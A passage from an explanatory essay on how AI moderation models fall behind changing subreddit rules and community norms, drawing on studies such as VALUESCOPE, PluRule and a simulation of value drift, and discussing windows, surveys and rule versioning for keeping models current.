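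New rules also start without a useful record of moderation decisions. The 15 moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) had no foolproof way to detect AI-generated content and relied on rules of thumb. Their early decisions would be poor training data even if the rule itself were sensible.

Many of the AI rules concern images. A ban that covers text is a problem for a model meant to follow the community's rules, because every comment it posted would break the ban. It could still help the moderators, or help a member privately.

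### Norms can shift while the text stays the same

Members can start to reward different behaviour without anybody editing a rule. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, looked for such shifts in 13 subreddits about politics, finance, science and gender, using comments from 2019 to 2023. They had a language model rewrite real comments to be more or less humorous, polite, supportive and so on, without changing their content. A second model, trained on the subreddit's votes, then predicted a score for each version. If it predicts 2 for "ty!" and 5 for "thank you", the subreddit seems to prefer the more formal wording. When tested on pairs of real comments, the vote-trained models picked the higher-scoring one about 74 per cent of the time.

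In r/republican and r/democrats, the preference for humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US presidential election and then declined until 2023. Part of the peak may come from higher traffic, since elections bring more people to politics subreddits and more votes can enlarge all score differences. But r/libertarian had no such peak and became more supportive over the whole period.

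The clearest case is r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit known for profane jargon and aggressive trading. In 2021, members who disliked its culture started r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new subreddit gradually favoured supportive comments more and jokes less, while the original moved in the opposite direction. Some of the original's shift probably came just from its unhappiest members leaving.

The researchers didn't compare these shifts with the written rules. But rulebooks rarely cover humour, so preferences in these subreddits could have changed without the moderators changing any rules. A developer who checked only for rule changes would then have had no reason to retrain the model.

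Norms shifted more where members felt strongly about a kind of behaviour but disagreed about it. Strength of feeling and agreement together explained between 9 and 28 per cent of the variation in later change, depending on the behaviour, so they are useful as a warning that a norm may change but predict the change poorly.

### Old decisions and new rules

Out-of-date material also affects researchers' tests. For PluRule, Kachwala and colleagues matched moderators' comments from 2005 to early 2023 with rules from November 2025, because Reddit's data service supplies only current rules. Even the newest moderators' comments were about 32 months old by then. At one change every 378 days, a typical subreddit would have changed its rules two or three times in that period. The r/santamonica comment about working for Dell dates from December 2020, almost five years before the researchers collected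 the rules that GPT-5.2 had to choose from.

Their software matches moderators' comments to rules by meaning, so it can cope with rules that moderators have renumbered or reworded. It can't match old comments about deleted rules, so those violations drop out of the dataset, which overrepresents long-lived rules as a result. New rules can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A comment that was acceptable in 2016 might break a rule that moderators added in 2021. A model that applied the new rule would lose a point because the answer key lists the comment as compliant.

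Kachwala and colleagues acknowledge that some matches may be anachronistic, but nobody has counted them. Their check confirmed 96 of 100 labels, but it doesn't show how many matches are anachronistic, because the people doing it also chose from the current rules. Someone could use the dated rule histories from Leibmann and colleagues to rerun the test on decisions from April 2018 onwards, giving the model the rules in force at the time of each decision.

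### How far behind does a model fall?

How quickly a community's rules and values go out of date depends on how fast the values change and how quickly the model learns. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind studied this with equations and a simulation of 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. They represented each person's values as a point in 60 dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show the main result.

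Let V(t) be the person's values at step t, and M(t) the assistant's picture of them. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ is the weight given to the person's current values when the estimate of their values is updated. If λ = 0.1, the new estimate is 90 per cent old estimate and 10 per cent current values. This is a moving average in which older values count for less and less.

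Now suppose the person's values move by the same amount v at every step, so V(t+1) = V(t) + v, and the assistant has no influence on them. Write g(t) for the gap V(t) − M(t). Then

g(t+1) = V(t) + v − (1 − λ)M(t) − λV(t) = (1 − λ)g(t) + v

Each step removes a share λ of the gap and adds v. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal, that is when λg = v, so it settles at

g = v/λ

If a community's values move by v = 0.02 a step and the assistant's learning rate is λ = 0.1, the gap between the assistant's picture and the community's actual values approaches 0.2, which means the picture is ten steps out of date. An assistant that starts with a perfect picture would have a gap of 0.02 after one step, 0.038 after two and 0.13 after ten. A model that is never updated after training has a learning rate of zero, so its gap would grow without limit, reaching 0.48 after 24 steps.

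Tomašev and colleagues are more interested in what happens when the assistant influences its user. In this version, social conditions move by v at each step, and people adapt by closing a share w of the distance to them. Meanwhile the assistant pulls its user back towards its own, older picture by a share α of the gap between them. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they accept that it could equally be called influence. In the long run, the person is behind social conditions by

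v(α + λ)/(λw)

With v = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 as before, and the researchers' default w of 0.05, the person is 0.4 behind if the assistant has no influence and 0.8 behind at their default α of 0.1. The gap between the person and the assistant is 0.2 in both cases, because α doesn't affect it. A developer who only tested whether assistants agreed with their users would therefore not notice that the person had fallen further behind.

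In the simulation, people with a strongly influential assistant also took longer to recover after a sudden change in norms, especially when the assistant learned slowly. It helped if the assistant reduced its influence and learned faster after such a change. But this requires measuring how far the user is from the values that suit the new conditions. The researchers can calculate that distance in a simulation, whereas a real developer would need an indirect sign of it. They also assume that people should follow every change in social conditions, and acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a good change from a harmful one.

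This simulation concerns personal assistants and uses no data from real people or communities. A similar feedback loop could arise on a subreddit if a developer kept updating a moderation model on a record that included the model's own decisions. If the model made a share s of the recorded decisions and nobody corrected them, only the rest would provide information about the community. The effective learning rate would fall to λ(1 − s), and the gap would grow to v/(λ(1 − s)). In the example, the gap would be 0.4 if the model made half of the decisions and 2 if it made nine-tenths of them. The developer could avoid this by marking automatic decisions in the record and training only on the ones people made.

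### Keeping a model current

A model that reads a community's rules at run time uses the latest version, but if that version is out of date, the model will still follow it.

A developer who trains a model on a copy of the rules has to keep that copy up to date. If changes come at random every 378 days on average, a copy refreshed once a year is out of date about 36 per cent of the time, and one refreshed monthly about 4 per cent. Software can compare the copy with the current rules every night using very little computing power. Retraining the model takes much more, and many edits won't justify it.

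Past decisions are harder to keep current than rules. On r/opensource, a system that looks up similar past cases could match a new AI project to several that moderators approved before the ban. To prevent this, the developer has to store each decision with the version of the rules that applied to it. When a rule changes, software can then set aside the decisions that depended on the old version and keep the others.

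Using only recent decisions is simpler, but a window short enough to keep the model current may leave too few examples. If a developer trains on every decision from the past two years and weights them equally, the average example is a year old, and for values that change steadily the model is about a year behind. A six-month window cuts the lag to three months but leaves only a quarter of the examples. For a rule that moderators use twice a month, that leaves 12 decisions instead of 48, which is too few for moderators' mistakes to cancel out. It would make more sense to use a short window for rules that have changed recently and a long one for rules that haven't.

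If members' values have changed but the rules and the moderators' decisions have not, somebody has to ask the members what they value now. Moderators could survey them each year on whether to keep, reword or drop each rule, and a developer could stop training on any rule that nobody had renewed. Most rulebooks are short, so the survey would be too. Fast-growing communities may need one more often, though volunteer moderators who already struggle with their moderation queue may not want the extra work.

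### Has the community changed, or only its moderators?

A model that updates quickly will also pick up changes it shouldn't. A few moderators may have rewritten the rules to suit themselves, or newcomers may have outvoted the people who built the community.

Moderators often carry rules from one community to another. Van Koevering and colleagues found that a subreddit was more likely to adopt a rule against off-topic posts if it shared moderators with a subreddit that already had one. A new rule can therefore reflect a moderator's habits more than the members' wishes. But a moderator with experience elsewhere may well know what works, so shared moderators alone don't show that a few people have taken control of the rules. A developer can check whether there was a public discussion before the change and whether the moderators altered their plans in response.

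The same archive includes 504 cases in which moderators deleted a whole rulebook. The researchers think moderators usually do this in protest or when they abandon the subreddit. Software that copied the change automatically would treat the deletion as permission for everything.

Newcomers are a more difficult case because they are members too. Suppose 20 per cent of a subreddit's 1,000 long-standing members want to relax a rule, and then 3,000 people join, 80 per cent of whom want the same. Overall support rises from 20 to 65 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Group-aware consensus, treating long-standing members and newcomers as separate groups, would give the change a score of only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if long-standing members could always block a change, the community would be stuck with the values of whoever arrived first, much as the simulated assistants hold their users to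 past values.

*VALUESCOPE* found that users of r/wallstreetbets were more polite, supportive and formal, and joked less, when they wrote on r/stocks. If newcomers adapt to a community in the same way, a survey in their first weeks would exaggerate how much the community has changed. Early reactions to a new rule can also mislead. The small improvement in members' opinion that Leibmann and colleagues measured faded after about six months. A developer could therefore survey the same members just after a change and again six months later, and report the results for long-standing members and newcomers separately.

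Until the second survey, the model can follow the new rule inside the community, where moderators have the authority to make it and can reverse it the same day. Training is harder to undo, so a developer should wait for the survey's results before training a model on the change, particularly if people will use that model elsewhere. Repealing a protective rule calls for more caution. If moderators drop a rule against publishing members' addresses, the people at risk may be few, and some may leave before anyone surveys them.
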